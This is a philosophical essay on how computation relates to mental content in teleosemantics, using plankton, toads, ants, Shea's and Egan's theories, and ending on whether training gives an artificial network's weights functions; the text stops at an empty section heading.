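Even if the plankton represents food, computing AND is not the same thing as representing food, because either can go wrong without the other. Coelho Mollo points out that a system can misrepresent without miscomputing if it is in the wrong environment, and that by a fluke it could miscompute without misrepresenting. For example, a plankton under a ship's floodlight swims up at midnight and finds nothing to eat. Its signal was false, but its visual system computed AND correctly. A damaged plankton might send the same signal in darkness when food happened to be above it, and then the signal would be true although the computation was wrong.

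This argument works less well on Karen Neander's theory. She thinks a perceptual state represents what the perceptual system has the function of responding to, where a system responds to something if that thing causes it to do something else. Bright light causes the plankton's signal and food near the surface doesn't, so on her theory the signal would mean that there is bright light at both receptors. The signal under the floodlight is then true. The signal in darkness is false whether or not there is food, and it is also a miscomputation. The signal gets its content from the function of producing it in response to bright light at both receptors, which is hard to distinguish from the function of computing AND.

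Fresco and colleagues could still say that Neander's theory specifies what a perceptual representation represents without settling what makes something a representation. Sweat glands have the function of responding to overheating, but nobody thinks that sweat represents heat. If the plankton's signal does count as a representation, though, then on Neander's theory what the signal means is nearly the same as what the system computes.

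### What remains of independence

On the definitional reading, one can say what a system computes without mentioning content. This still seems true, at least if Millikan is right about which contents there are. Two species of plankton might both swim up in bright light, one because food gathers there and the other because mates do. Their signals would differ in content, but both species would compute AND. To work out what they compute, we need to know which differences in light affected their success, but not what the success consisted in.

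A defender of the semantic view can reply that we have still relied on which states share a content, and that is all Shagrir requires. If Millikan is right, the two sides may be describing the same facts in different words. Fresco and colleagues accept that someone could combine the semantic view with their proposal, but they argue that their proposal removes one of the main reasons for holding it, because functions now solve the problem that content was supposed to solve. This clearly favors function over content only if those functions don't also give the states their content.

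On the existence reading, some actual systems compute although their states have no content. An imaginary animal can't establish this, but a real one like it would on Schulte's or Sterelny's theory. On Millikan's it wouldn't, so the example would have to be a system without suitable senders and receivers. Fresco and colleagues require a consumer, which makes such a system harder to find.

The explanatory reading, on which computation helps to explain content, faces the most serious problem. On Fresco and colleagues' proposal, the animal's past success with food determines what its visual system computes. If Millikan is right, that success also determines what its signals mean, so neither the computation nor the content explains the other. Coelho Mollo's version avoids this problem because he identifies a computation by the system's functional organisation, not by what the animal's movements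 achieve.

### What the toad's signal means

Coelho Mollo also thinks that selection is better at determining computations than contents. His example is a simplified toad, which shoots out its tongue when a small dark thing moves across its visual field. In the toad's habitat such things are usually edible insects, so selection favoured the circuit that makes the toad snap. But this history doesn't settle whether activity in the circuit means that there is an insect, food or a moving dark spot, because what ancestral toads detected and ate was usually all three.

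A standard response is that selection favours a trait *for* only some of its properties, as it favoured hearts for pumping blood and not for the sound they make. This doesn't settle the toad's case, because detecting the dark spot and eating the food both helped toads survive.

Bergman, following Manolo Martínez, describes the choice as one between how often the signal is true and how much a true signal is worth on average. Suppose a toad snaps at 100 dark spots, of which 80 are nutritious and worth one unit each. If the signal means "dark spot", it is true all 100 times, but a true signal is worth 0.8 units on average. If it means "food", it is true 80 times, and each true signal is worth a full unit.

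Millikan favours food as the content of the toad's signal, because the system that catches prey needs food. Neander favours something small, dark and moving, because the toad's visual system doesn't respond to nutritional value and so can't have been selected for responding to it. She also finds it odd to say that a healthy toad makes a mistake whenever it snaps at something inedible, since its visual system is working as it should.

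Both theories can assign contents that seem wrong. A fly that carries a disease doesn't help a toad survive, so Millikan's theory seems to imply that the toad's signal means "uninfected food", and perhaps also that no crow is standing nearby. Neander has to explain why the signal doesn't just mean the pattern of light on the toad's retina, since the toad detects the spot by means of that light. She answers that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the spot, and not the other way round. According to Bergman, many critics think this answer fails.

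Coelho Mollo says computation has no such problem. On his view, a computation is a function from inputs to outputs, identified by physical or functional states, and equivalent functions are the same function. The toad's circuit takes in certain signals from the eye and sends out a command to snap, and this description is the same whether the circuit represents insects, food or dark spots.

This deals with the labelling problem. A two-level gate that we can call AND or OR has a single pattern of inputs and outputs. The two labels describe that same pattern, so selection doesn't have to distinguish between them. This leaves open what the gate's states stand for, but Coelho Mollo doesn't think that is a question about computation.

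The grouping problem is different because the functions aren't equivalent. When one of the plankton's receptors registers bright light and the other registers none, the AND reading gives 0 and the OR reading gives 1, although both count upward movement as 1. The AND reading distinguishes bright light from dim, the OR reading distinguishes dim light from none, and the three-valued function does both. But selection doesn't always favour one of these functions over the others. If moving sideways benefits a feeding animal no more than drifting does, distinguishing three levels of light helped its ancestors no more than distinguishing bright light from everything else. Either description explains their success, just as "insect" and "food" both explain the toad's.

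Artiga distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy in content. In the horizontal kind, the candidate contents are at different points on a causal path, such as light on the retina and the insect that reflected it. In the vertical kind, they are different properties of one thing, such as being an insect and being nutritious. The grouping problem resembles the vertical kind because dim light is also less than bright, and we have to decide which of these properties the system is supposed to respond to.

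Coelho Mollo can choose the three-valued function because it is the one the system's organisation supports. But then the organisation determines how finely to divide the states, and teleology establishes only that the system is for computing. This position is reasonable, but it doesn't support his claim that selection alone can identify computations finely enough.

### Choosing a content, or accepting several

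Artiga thinks we can reduce the vertical kind of indeterminacy by asking which property explains the others. His example is a set of neurons that a dragonfly uses to catch prey, which it does in about 95 per cent of attempts. Suppose for simplicity that it eats only mosquitoes. We first list the properties that explain why catching the prey helped, such as being a mosquito, being small and being nutritious. These properties tend to occur together. Being a mosquito helps to explain why the prey is small and nutritious, whereas being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious. So the neurons represent a mosquito. Similarly, honeybees that collect water to cool their hive represent water, because being H₂O explains why it is a liquid, evaporates and cools things.

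The method gives plausible answers in these cases, but real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being an aphid explains being small and nutritious just as well as being a mosquito does, and neither explains the other. Artiga accepts that the content is then something like "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", and says that "bug" would be approximately right. Another difficulty is that he measures explanations partly by how many of the other properties they explain, and that number depends on whether we list "small" as one property or divide it into several.

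The method doesn't help much with grouping. The light is less than bright because it is dim, and not the reverse, so the test would favour the finer division. But the light is dim because its intensity is exactly 412 micromoles, so the test would favour a still finer one. Artiga could avoid these ever finer divisions by considering only properties needed to explain the animal's success. But whether we need to distinguish dim light from darkness depends on whether we are explaining feeding, dispersal or both, which was the original problem.

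Bergman thinks that teleosemanticists should accept some indeterminacy, which he compares to vagueness. It may be indeterminate exactly who counts as bald, but we still communicate well with the word because nobody would apply it to a man with a full head of hair. Similarly, the toad's signal could be indeterminate between "dark spot", "insect" and "food", but it certainly doesn't mean "helicopter". If a talking toad heard a sentence with the same indeterminate meaning, it would still know where to aim its tongue.

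Bergman's main argument is that philosophers can't agree on which content a correct theory should assign to the toad's signal, even before they choose a theory. He thinks the best explanation is that no single answer is correct. On his view, the signal has several contents, one of which better explains what the toad can discriminate and another why its behaviour makes sense. Some of these philosophers could instead be mistaken. But Bergman's explanation is attractive here because both sides accept the same history of selection and seem to differ only about which part of it to call content.

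If he is right, a defender of the semantic view has to solve the toad's problem before using content to solve the grouping problem. Suppose the plankton's states represent levels of light. Then "none", "dim" and "bright" have three different contents, and the system computes the three-valued function. Suppose instead that they represent the prospects of food near the surface. Then "none" and "dim" share a content for a feeding animal, and the system computes AND. If the states represent both light and food, the system computes both functions. If there is no fact about which they represent, content can't determine which function the system computes.

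### Content as a cause

Cognitive scientists generally assume that a computation runs the same way whatever its states represent. Some philosophers infer that content is causally irrelevant to what we do. Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, call this the sensitivity argument. Its conclusion is hard to believe, since someone who goes to the fridge for milk seems to go because she thinks there is milk in it. Harbecke and Shagrir argue that content can be causally relevant even if computation is insensitive to it. They rely on the fact that one physical state can realise several formal structures at once, and they stay neutral about exactly how higher-level causes relate to physical ones.

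Shagrir's fruit sorter suggests how such an argument might go. Its circuit goes through the same voltages whatever they represent, but because 3–4 V represents oranges, its OR structure is the one relevant to how it tells oranges from apples. Content would then help explain the sorting, although neither structure responds to content.

It is less clear that this makes content a *cause*. If we moved the device to an orchard where 3–4 V represented apples, the same voltages would still produce the same movements. The move would affect only whether the device sorted the fruit correctly. Egan would presumably say that the causal facts explain the movements and the content is a gloss. A wide function could also replace content in the argument, because what the device is for could equally make its OR structure the relevant one. To show that content is causally relevant, we would then also have to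 show that content, and not function, determines which structure is relevant.

*Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) argues against Egan more directly. Egan thinks that the mathematical function a system computes is enough to explain its cognitive capacity, without the gloss. The paper argues that in some areas of cognitive neuroscience, content meets criteria for explanatory relevance drawn from Egan's own work. Content could meet these criteria even if it plays no part in determining what a system computes. A biologist could say that the plankton swims to an empty surface under a floodlight because it misrepresents where the food is. The biologist could still identify the computation as AND from the animal's receptors, its consumer and the history of both.

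## Explaining representation by computation

Coelho Mollo holds that computation helps to explain content, so he needs a way to identify the computation first. Developing suggestions by Piccinini and Miłkowski, he argued in 2021 that teleological function helps to determine what a system computes, and that a theory of representation needn't use function again to determine content.

On this proposal, one first looks for a mechanism whose function is to compute, and for the vehicles it processes. One then looks for a further relation between some of those vehicles and things in the world that gives the vehicles content. Coelho Mollo doesn't commit to a particular relation. It could also involve selection, as teleosemantic theories require, but one attraction of his approach is that it doesn't have to.

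He is trying to avoid two problems. Theories that use selection to determine content have trouble with the toad's signal, and theories that don't use selection tend to imply that almost everything has content. He thinks selection causes less trouble if it only has to identify computations.

### What the computation contributes

Identifying the computation reduces the number of things that could be representations. Glial cells and blood vessels keep neurons working, much as a fan and a battery keep a laptop working. As far as anyone knows, they take no part in the computation, so on this proposal they represent nothing. This is a real advantage over theories that rely on correlation alone. Blood flow in the brain correlates with what a person is looking at, which is why brain scans are informative, but nobody thinks that blood represents faces. (A paper map represents a city without computing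 anything, but Coelho Mollo's claim is only about states inside cognitive systems.)

The proposal also avoids explaining content in a circle, because Coelho Mollo identifies computations by a system's organisation and function.

Computation also explains how a vehicle can have effects. A voltage moves a robot's arm regardless of what the voltage represents, and an account of how the circuit implements its computation specifies which differences in voltage matter.

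On the selected-effects theory, whether something has a function depends on its past. An exact copy of a brain would behave in the same way without that past, so the function seems to make no difference to what happens. Coelho Mollo responds to this worry by arguing that the facts that make something a computing system needn't be the facts that give it its effects. A genuine pound coin has to come from the Royal Mint, but a vending machine responds to its size, weight and metal, and would accept a perfect forgery. The genuine coin still operates the machine. Similarly, a circuit counts as a computing circuit because of its history, but its voltages produce its effects.

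This reply seems right, but it shows only that the vehicle causes behaviour, not that the state's function or content does. History can still help to cause the wiring that produces behaviour, even though it doesn't produce the behaviour directly. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, discusses Dretske's example of an animal that learns to reach left or right for a peanut. One of its internal states correlates with the peanut's location, and because of this, learning connects that state to the reaching movement.

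### States in the middle

Selection favours animals for what they do, and most of the states between an animal's senses and its muscles influence that only slightly and indirectly. In 2012 Rosa Cao argued that this is a problem for teleosemantics. She thinks a signal carries genuine meaning only for a receiver that has some flexibility in how it responds and can gain rewards from its environment by responding. Unlike an animal, a single neuron hardly meets these conditions. Neurons mostly receive signals from other neurons, so at most such a signal could mean something like "the previous neuron is active". Giving the signal that meaning adds nothing to saying that one neuron made another fire. Cao concluded that representing the outside world requires a receiver the size of the whole organism.

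Functions to compute also depend on selection, so they seem to face the same problem. Coelho Mollo's solution is to start with the whole system and work down. Selection favoured a complicated procedure that leads from sensory signals to useful movements. We take the procedure apart to find out what each component contributes, and making that contribution is the component's function.

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan cites C. R. Gallistel's theory that the Tunisian desert ant keeps an internal record of its position as it forages. A simplified ant might measure each stretch of its outward walk in steps, add the stretches together and walk the total distance back. Selection would have favoured the whole procedure because it got ants home. The circuit that combines the stretches would have the function of adding, because that is what it contributed to the procedure. This description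 of the circuit helps to explain how the ant gets home, unlike the description "the previous neuron is active".

The behaviour of the whole system doesn't determine what its parts do. Another species might find its way home with a look-up table that stores an answer for every combination of stretches, and then none of the animal's circuits would have the function of adding. Shea thinks there is still a fact about which procedure an animal uses, because each step of the procedure has to correspond to a causal step inside the animal.

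A single mechanism can be divided into components in more than one way. Suppose an insect steers by the brightness *a* at its left eye and *b* at its right. One neuron's activity corresponds to *a* + *b*, and another's to *a* − *b*. The left-hand muscles respond to the sum of the two activities, 2*a*, and the right-hand muscles respond to the first minus the second, 2*b*. If each neuron is a component, one has the function of adding and the other has the function of subtracting. If the pair is a single component, its function is just to pass on the two brightness readings, and neither neuron has a function of its own.

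Both descriptions fit the wiring and the insect's behaviour, so Coelho Mollo needs a reason to prefer one of them. It would help if some other circuit used the sum by itself, for instance to adjust the eyes on a bright day. Without something of this kind, selection for steering doesn't settle what the individual neurons are for. (It is a further question whether artificial networks have a preferred set of parts.)

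Decomposition also doesn't show that the components represent anything. Coelho Mollo leaves open whether some intermediate states have content, such as those that form a map of the animal's surroundings. The alternative, which Cao suggests, is that only the whole animal or its whole brain represents things, while the parts merely compute. This would be a large change for cognitive scientists, who routinely say what particular brain areas represent, but they could keep their explanations of how those areas process signals.

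### Two ways to go wrong

Like the plankton, the simplified ant can compute correctly and still misrepresent. It also illustrates the other combinations of correct and incorrect computation and representation. Suppose it walks north in two stretches, each 20 metres as measured by its steps. On firm sand, it ends up 40 metres from its nest. If the second stretch is over loose sand, its feet slip and it covers only 10 metres, so it ends up 30 metres away. A healthy ant adds 20 and 20 and gets 40, which is the true distance only on firm sand. A damaged ant that gets 30 has added incorrectly, but its result matches the true distance when the second stretch is over loose sand.

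| | Represents its distance correctly | Misrepresents its distance |
|---|---|---|
| Computes correctly | Healthy ant on firm sand: total 40 m, distance 40 m | Healthy ant on loose sand: total 40 m, distance 30 m |
| Miscomputes | Damaged ant on loose sand: total 30 m, distance 30 m | Damaged ant on firm sand: total 30 m, distance 40 m |

On loose sand, the healthy ant computes correctly in a misleading environment, while the damaged ant gets the right answer only because its two errors cancel out. If both then walk home over firm ground, the healthy ant goes 10 metres past the nest and the damaged ant reaches it. A biologist who saw only this trip would misidentify the damaged ant, and would need to watch both forage on firm sand as well.

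The table's columns depend on what the total represents. If the total represents how far the ant has walked by its own measure, rather than its distance from the nest, then the healthy ant on loose sand hasn't misrepresented anything. The rows don't depend on what the total represents, which supports Coelho Mollo's claim that we can assess a computation before we know its content.

The distinction also helps with an objection that Robert Cummins and Tyler Burge have raised against teleosemantics. They point out that selection favours successful behaviour rather than accuracy, which can take more effort than it is worth. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle may live longer than a more discriminating one, even if there is hardly ever a fox. Coelho Mollo thinks success and correct computation don't differ in this way, because selection gave the rabbit's circuit the function of computing whatever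 contributed to success. The circuit can therefore compute correctly every time the rabbit bolts. But if the rabbit's alarm means that there is a fox, most of its alarms are false, and the function of computing doesn't explain why. If selection plays no part in determining content, the further relation has to explain how error is possible.

### Resemblance and information

One candidate for this relation is structural resemblance. The distances between dots on a map match the distances between towns, so a traveller can plan a journey on the map. Brain states might likewise represent places because the relations among the states match the relations among the places.

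The difficulty is that such matches are extremely common. Shea remarks that, under a suitable pairing, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already matched the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before the British surveyed the country. Resemblance also runs in both directions, so a town resembles the map that represents it, but the town doesn't represent the map.

Coelho Mollo's requirement excludes the pebbles, because they don't compute. It helps less in deciding what a genuine vehicle represents. Suppose an animal's circuits respond to the order in which three of its states occur. That order matches three places along a path and three meals in a day equally well. Coelho Mollo accepts that something else has to narrow down the contents, such as what matters to the animal's behaviour or how it detects its own errors. Until we know what narrows them down, a match is only weak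 evidence that the states represent anything in particular.

Information is another candidate. By Dretske's original standard, as *Informational Theories of Content and Mental* explains, a state R carries information about a state of affairs S if, given certain background conditions, P(S | R) = 1, while P(S) < 1 given those conditions alone. Hardly anything in nature meets this standard. It also rules out error, because R can carry the information that there is a fox only when there is one.

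A lower standard allows error but lets a signal represent too many things. Suppose, with invented figures, that a toad's signal raises the probability of food from 0.2 to 0.8 and the probability of a moving dark spot from 0.3 to 0.95, so it carries information about both. If the strongest correlation always determined the content, the signal would probably represent the state of the toad's retina, which is causally closer to the signal than either.

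Neuroscientists often look for this kind of evidence by recording a neuron's firing rate and finding out which stimuli it varies with. But Shea observes that they also tend to assume that information matters only if the brain uses it. For example, small differences in when two neurons fire might carry a lot of information about a stimulus, but would be of little interest if no other neuron could detect them.

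### Relations that a system exploits

Shea's theory begins with task functions. These are typically outcomes that a system achieves from a variety of starting points and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. On this theory, a vehicle represents a condition if it correlates with that condition and the correlation directly helps explain how the system performs its task.

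Shea's toy example is a device that moves along a line until it reaches a power source. One internal state, r, varies with the device's position, and another, t, with the location of the source. The device computes δ = t − r and moves at a speed that depends on δ. If the source is at 7 and the device starts at 3, δ is 4 and the device moves forward. When r reaches 7, δ is 0 and the device stops. On his theory, r represents the device's position, t represents the location of the source, and δ represents the distance between them.

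Suppose a lamp at one end of the line makes it gradually darker towards the other. Then r also correlates with brightness. But this correlation explains the device's success only if we add that brightness varies with position, so Shea excludes it as indirect. He applies the same test to the frog that snaps at flies. The frog's signal correlates with small black things, but this helped frogs to survive only because small black things were usually nutritious. The correlation with nutritious flying objects explains their survival directly.

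The test leaves some indeterminacy. Shea admits that t could represent the location of a power source or of somewhere worth reaching, since nothing in the device's history distinguishes the two. That seems acceptable for such a simple device.

Shea suggests gathering evidence about content by asking what would happen if a correlation were stronger or weaker. If r matches the device's position 95 per cent of the time, raising this to 100 per cent would make the device succeed more often. Making r a better guide to brightness would help less, because brightness is only a rough guide to position. He warns that the test can mislead. If the device had a backup mechanism, for instance, weakening an important correlation might make little difference.

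Shea also compares his theory with a method neuroscientists use in brain imaging. In one kind of experiment, people learn from feedback which of two images is more likely to earn a reward. The researchers list procedures that could produce the participants' choices, then look for brain areas whose activity varies with the quantities each procedure requires, such as the expected reward. A good fit is evidence that the brain uses that procedure, although Shea notes that some of the method's assumptions don't yet have strong support.

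Shea treats structural resemblance similarly. A resemblance helps determine what is represented only if later processing is sensitive to the relation among the vehicles, and the corresponding relation in the world matters to the task. In a rat's hippocampus, individual place cells fire when the rat is in particular places. As the rat explores, the cells for neighbouring places come to activate one another, and Shea argues that the rat uses these connections to choose short routes. The connections therefore represent which places are close together.

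Honeybee dances fail this requirement. Different dances indicate different locations of nectar, and the relations among the dances match the relations among the locations. But a bee follows one dance and flies off without using its relation to any other dance. Each dance carries information about a location, but the matching structure contributes nothing to the content. So to know whether a structure represents something, we have to find out what the system does with it.

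Shea's theory is probably the best developed candidate for Coelho Mollo's further relation, but it makes content depend on teleology. The task function determines which correlations count towards content, and Shea thinks it also affects which internal states count as vehicles. Like Coelho Mollo, he requires that we can describe the internal steps without mentioning content. Shea has since given a reason why functions, computations and useful relations to the world tend to occur together. Processes such as natural selection favour systems that achieve the same outcome in varied conditions, and one good way to do this is to compute over states that bear such relations.

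### Content as a gloss

Egan thinks cognitive scientists don't need a relation of this kind, because content about edges, limbs or flies belongs to the gloss, not to the computational theory proper. The theory proper describes the vehicles, the mathematical function and the procedure for computing it. It also includes facts about the normal environment that explain why computing this function is useful there.

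Her main example comes from David Marr's theory of vision. A filter takes in the light intensity at each point of the retinal image, smooths it and calculates how it changes across the image. Sharp changes often correspond to the edges of objects, so vision scientists say that later states represent edges. But the filter would compute the same mathematical function in an auditory system, where there would be no edges to represent.

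Egan also imagines a visual mechanism, Visua, whose states on Earth vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of a physical duplicate vary with shadows. An author writing one textbook for both planets might say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. The book would sell less well on Earth, because readers there want to know how animals see edges. Egan concludes that we choose contents to suit our explanatory interests.

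This shows that we choose how to describe what a state represents, but it does not show that our interests alone determine what the state represents. Shea could say that the mechanism represents edges on Earth and shadows on the other planet, because different correlations explain its success in each place. "Edgedow" would then be a less specific description of both.

Egan and Shea agree on more than it first appears. Egan's theory proper includes the fact that sharp changes in light usually correspond to physical boundaries, which is close to the correlation that Shea would cite. She also agrees that correlation isn't enough, and that the system has to use the state in an appropriate way. They disagree about whether these requirements narrow the correct contents to one or a few. Egan thinks that "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" are equally good candidates for what the frog represents,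 and that looking for the single correct one is rather pointless. Shea's ban on indirect correlations gives him a principled way to choose, but the result depends on which outcome needs explaining, since the frog both hits small moving targets and gets food. Shea thinks the frog's history determines which outcome that is, and if he is right, the content doesn't depend on what we choose to explain.

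Coelho Mollo sets Egan's view aside because she gives up on finding a natural relation that determines content. Her view also conflicts with his account of computation, because she holds that the inputs and outputs of a computation essentially represent numbers or other mathematical objects. She would therefore describe both kinds of error in the ant as misrepresentation. The damaged ant misrepresents the sum of 20 and 20, and the healthy ant on loose sand misrepresents its distance from the nest. But misrepresenting that distance is an error only relative to the task we want to explain, in this case getting home.

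Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, adds that a state of the same kind could have had a different content or none. She is still a realist about the vehicles, and Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call this combination uneasy. Shea's work suggests one possible reason. He thinks that a single vehicle for one task can divide into several for another, so if our interests determined which task we were explaining, they would also affect which vehicles we found.

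The same experiment can therefore support different conclusions. Suppose researchers disrupt the connections among a rat's place cells, and the rat starts taking longer routes but still recognises each place. Shea would take this as evidence that the connections represented which places were close together. Egan could accept it as evidence about how the rat computes its route, and agree that "represents which places are close together" is a helpful description, but she would deny that the researchers had discovered a further fact about content.

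## Whether training gives a network's parts functions

The connections in a rat's brain can have functions because the rat learned to navigate its surroundings and because similar brains helped its ancestors survive. An artificial network has no such ancestors, but it has been trained. Some philosophers think training gives the network's parts functions, roughly as natural selection gave the heart its function. Whether they are right depends on what training does to the network's weights.

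### One step of training

A network with a single weight, w, multiplies its input by w. In this example, w starts at 0.5, the input is 2 and the target is 3. The output is 1, so the squared loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient is 2 × 2 × (1 − 3) = −8, so raising the weight would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3. The network now outputs 2.6, and the loss is 0.16. Further steps move the weight to 1.46 and then towards 1.5, where the loss and the gradient are both 0.

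An engineer could also have reached the weight of 1.3 by trial and error. Suppose she makes four copies of the network with random weights of 0.2, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.1. Their losses are 6.76, 1.44, 0.16 and 1.44, so she keeps the third and deletes the others.

Either way, the network has a weight of 1.3 because of how that weight affects the loss. But the engineer chose 1.3 after comparing it with three other weights, whereas gradient descent calculated how a slightly different weight would affect the loss and overwrote the old one. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) makes training sound more like trial and error than it is, by describing it as making small changes and checking whether they would have improved the score.

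Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is a form of artificial selection. They think the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in minimising the loss, because weights that reduce errors tend to persist, as traits that increase fitness do. They concede that mutations are random, while training adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss. They don't think this difference matters to teleosemantic theories, because natural selection and training both optimise something, and so provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

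They are probably right that randomness isn't essential, but optimisation seems too weak a requirement. A marble in a bowl also moves in whichever direction lowers its energy until it stops at the bottom, but resting there isn't its function. One could reply that somebody chose the network's loss for a reason, while nobody chose what the marble minimises, but then the goal comes from the designer and not from the optimisation.

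### Do weights compete?

*Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) defends a stricter account of which processes confer functions. According to this generalised selected-effects theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused its differential reproduction or retention in a population. Garson includes retention because neurons don't have offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do. This lets a brain acquire new functions within a lifetime. For instance, literate people have a brain area for recognising written words, although writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced this area.

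The reference to a population is meant to exclude rocks. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but their hardness isn't *for* resisting erosion, and a rock that crumbles hasn't malfunctioned. Garson first argued that the rocks don't form a population because they don't affect one another's chances of lasting. Critics then pointed out that rocks in a tumbler do affect one another's chances. Garson now requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects through their use of a common resource. This condition excludes rocks in a tumbler but includes animals at a water hole.

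The engineer's four networks arguably meet it too, if we count the single place in her finished product as the resource. The lone weight under gradient descent has nothing to compete with, but real networks have many weights, which affect one another. Suppose we add a second weight, also starting at 0.5 and receiving the same input, so that the output is the sum of the two products. Training takes both weights to 0.75. If we freeze one at 0.5, the other rises to 1. Error is therefore a limited resource, and how far one weight grows depends on how much error the other leaves for it to correct.

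On a larger scale, *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) similarly treats gradient descent in a network with more weights than it needs as a selective force that strengthens useful patterns of weights and weakens the rest.

This comes close to Garson's definition, but neither weight in the example disappears. Engineers fix the number of weights before training, and training changes only their values, so it is hard to say which weights have outlasted others. Pruning would change this, because engineers sometimes delete connections whose weights have ended up near zero, and one of these weights might have stayed small because others had already corrected the error. The surviving connections would then have a history of differential retention. But it would be odd if deleting some nearly idle connections gave the remaining ones functions they had lacked a moment earlier.

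### Selection and construction in the brain

In *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, Garson (2012) contrasts two ways in which activity shapes the brain's connections. In neural selection, the brain produces too many connections, and competition eliminates some of them. In neural construction, activity makes connections grow where the brain needs them. Hebb's rule is the standard example of construction. If one cell repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them gets stronger, and no other connection has to get weaker.

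The classic evidence for competition comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments on kittens in the 1960s. Normally about 80 per cent of the cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes. When Hubel and Wiesel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye for the first few months, the vast majority of the cells came to respond only to the other eye. Kittens raised in complete darkness kept roughly the normal proportion, so disuse can't explain the change. The deprived eye lost its connections because the other eye was active. Freezing one of the two weights similarly tests whether what happens to one connection depends on the other.

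Garson thinks neural selection creates new functions, while neural construction at best amplifies existing ones. He argues that nearly all learning in the brain reinforces itself, because using a connection tends to make the brain use it more. If self-reinforcement were enough to give a group of neurons a function, almost anything the neurons did together would be the group's function, including producing a seizure. Wright's definition faces the same problem in the case of the man who couldn't let go of the pole.

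Gradient descent looks more like construction. It strengthens connections where they would help and doesn't need to produce a surplus first. But unlike Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection whether or not the result is any good, gradient descent responds to error. Training would tend to weaken a pattern of activity that raised the loss, however often the pattern occurred. Garson's worry about seizures therefore doesn't apply to gradient descent, even if his definition still excludes it.

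On that definition, a weight of 1.3 may have a function if it was kept because it did better than three other values, but not if it was found using calculus. This is hard to accept when the weight's effect on the loss explains it equally well in both cases. Garson could reply that he is defining biological function, and that he already treats artefacts as an exception to the rule that inanimate things have no functions. That would be fair, but we would then need another account of the functions of a network's parts.

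### Competing responses

The case for selection is better for what the network does than for its weights. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber 2024) describes a simple model of reinforcement learning, in which a system chooses a response at random and raises that response's learning weight if it succeeds. Suppose three responses each start with a learning weight of 1, and the first succeeds, so its weight rises to 2. Its chance of being chosen next rises from a third to a half, and the chance of each of the others falls to a quarter. If we read these chances as shares of a population, successful individuals have had more offspring.

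Biologists describe such changes with the replicator equation, dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), where pᵢ is a type's share of the population, fᵢ is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness. The shares always add up to 1, so one type's share can grow only if another's shrinks. The weights in a network have no such constraint, and training can increase all of them at once.

Garson thinks that reinforcing one behaviour over another is enough to give the reinforced behaviour a function, even if every change in the underlying synapses is construction. By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning could give a function to a language model's disposition to answer questions politely without giving one to any of its weights. The analogy is weaker for ordinary next-word training. The model's probabilities for the possible next words compete, because they add up to 1, but the training program raises the probability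 of the word that came next in the text without first having the model choose a word.

### Designers, users and feedback

On Millikan's account, a network's parts could have functions without competing with each other. Suppose a chameleon in a new environment produces a pattern that no chameleon has had before. Selection can't have favoured that pattern, but it did favour the skin mechanism that produced it, which hides chameleons by producing patterns. The new pattern therefore has what Millikan calls a derived function of hiding the animal. Brandon Conley uses this idea against Garson, arguing that synapses can get derived functions from the mechanism that prunes them.

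A training program is a good candidate for such a mechanism. Its designers made it to produce weights that do a certain job, so the weights would have the derived function of doing that job, regardless of how the program found them. Garson objects that it is often unclear which mechanism a derived function comes from. For example, the brain's area for written words might get its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating or for tracking correlations of any kind. A training program is easier to identify because someone wrote it, but we still have to decide what it is for.

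Cappelen and Dever imagine a credit-scoring network, SmartCredit, that a bank trained on millions of old cases to reproduce human assessors' scores. An applicant called Lucie gets 550, a very poor score, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. They point out that with different training data, the same initial program might have ended up assessing people's politics or guessing their favourite films.

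Suppose the old assessors unfairly marked down anyone who had recently moved house, and that Lucie has just moved but would reliably repay a loan. Whether the network has made a mistake depends on where its function comes from.

| Source of the function | What the network should do | Is 550 a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's intention | Estimate how likely people are to repay | Yes |
| The training loss | Match the old assessors' scores | No |
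| A user who wants to advertise costly loans to people with poor scores | Find people whom other lenders will refuse | No |
| Feedback that has kept the network in service | Whatever made the bank keep it, such as profitable lending | Probably |

The user's purpose has the weakest claim to be the network's function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers developed it to displace water and have apparently never changed the basic formula to lubricate better. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that Play-Doh's function changed and WD-40's didn't. Similarly, the network doesn't acquire a new function if the advertiser merely uses SmartCredit's scores, but it might if he retrained it on which customers took out his loans.

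The idea of feedback comes from Shea's account, on which a system's functions depend on the outcomes that stabilised its behaviour. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this account to language models and suggests that their training history might determine when their behaviour counts as successful. Shea's account doesn't require a population of competitors, so it suits gradient descent better than Garson's does. It also allows a network's functions to differ from what its training loss measures, because a network can remain in use for other reasons.

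The bank's intention and the loss are harder to rank. The loss matters more for explaining why SmartCredit has its weights, because the bank's wishes affected them only through the data and loss it chose. But it would be strange to ignore what the bank built SmartCredit for when judging whether it is doing its job. A derived function seems to follow the bank's intention, because matching the old scores was only a means of judging credit. However, training did not make any part of the network better at judging credit where the assessors had judged it badly.

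### Which part has the function?

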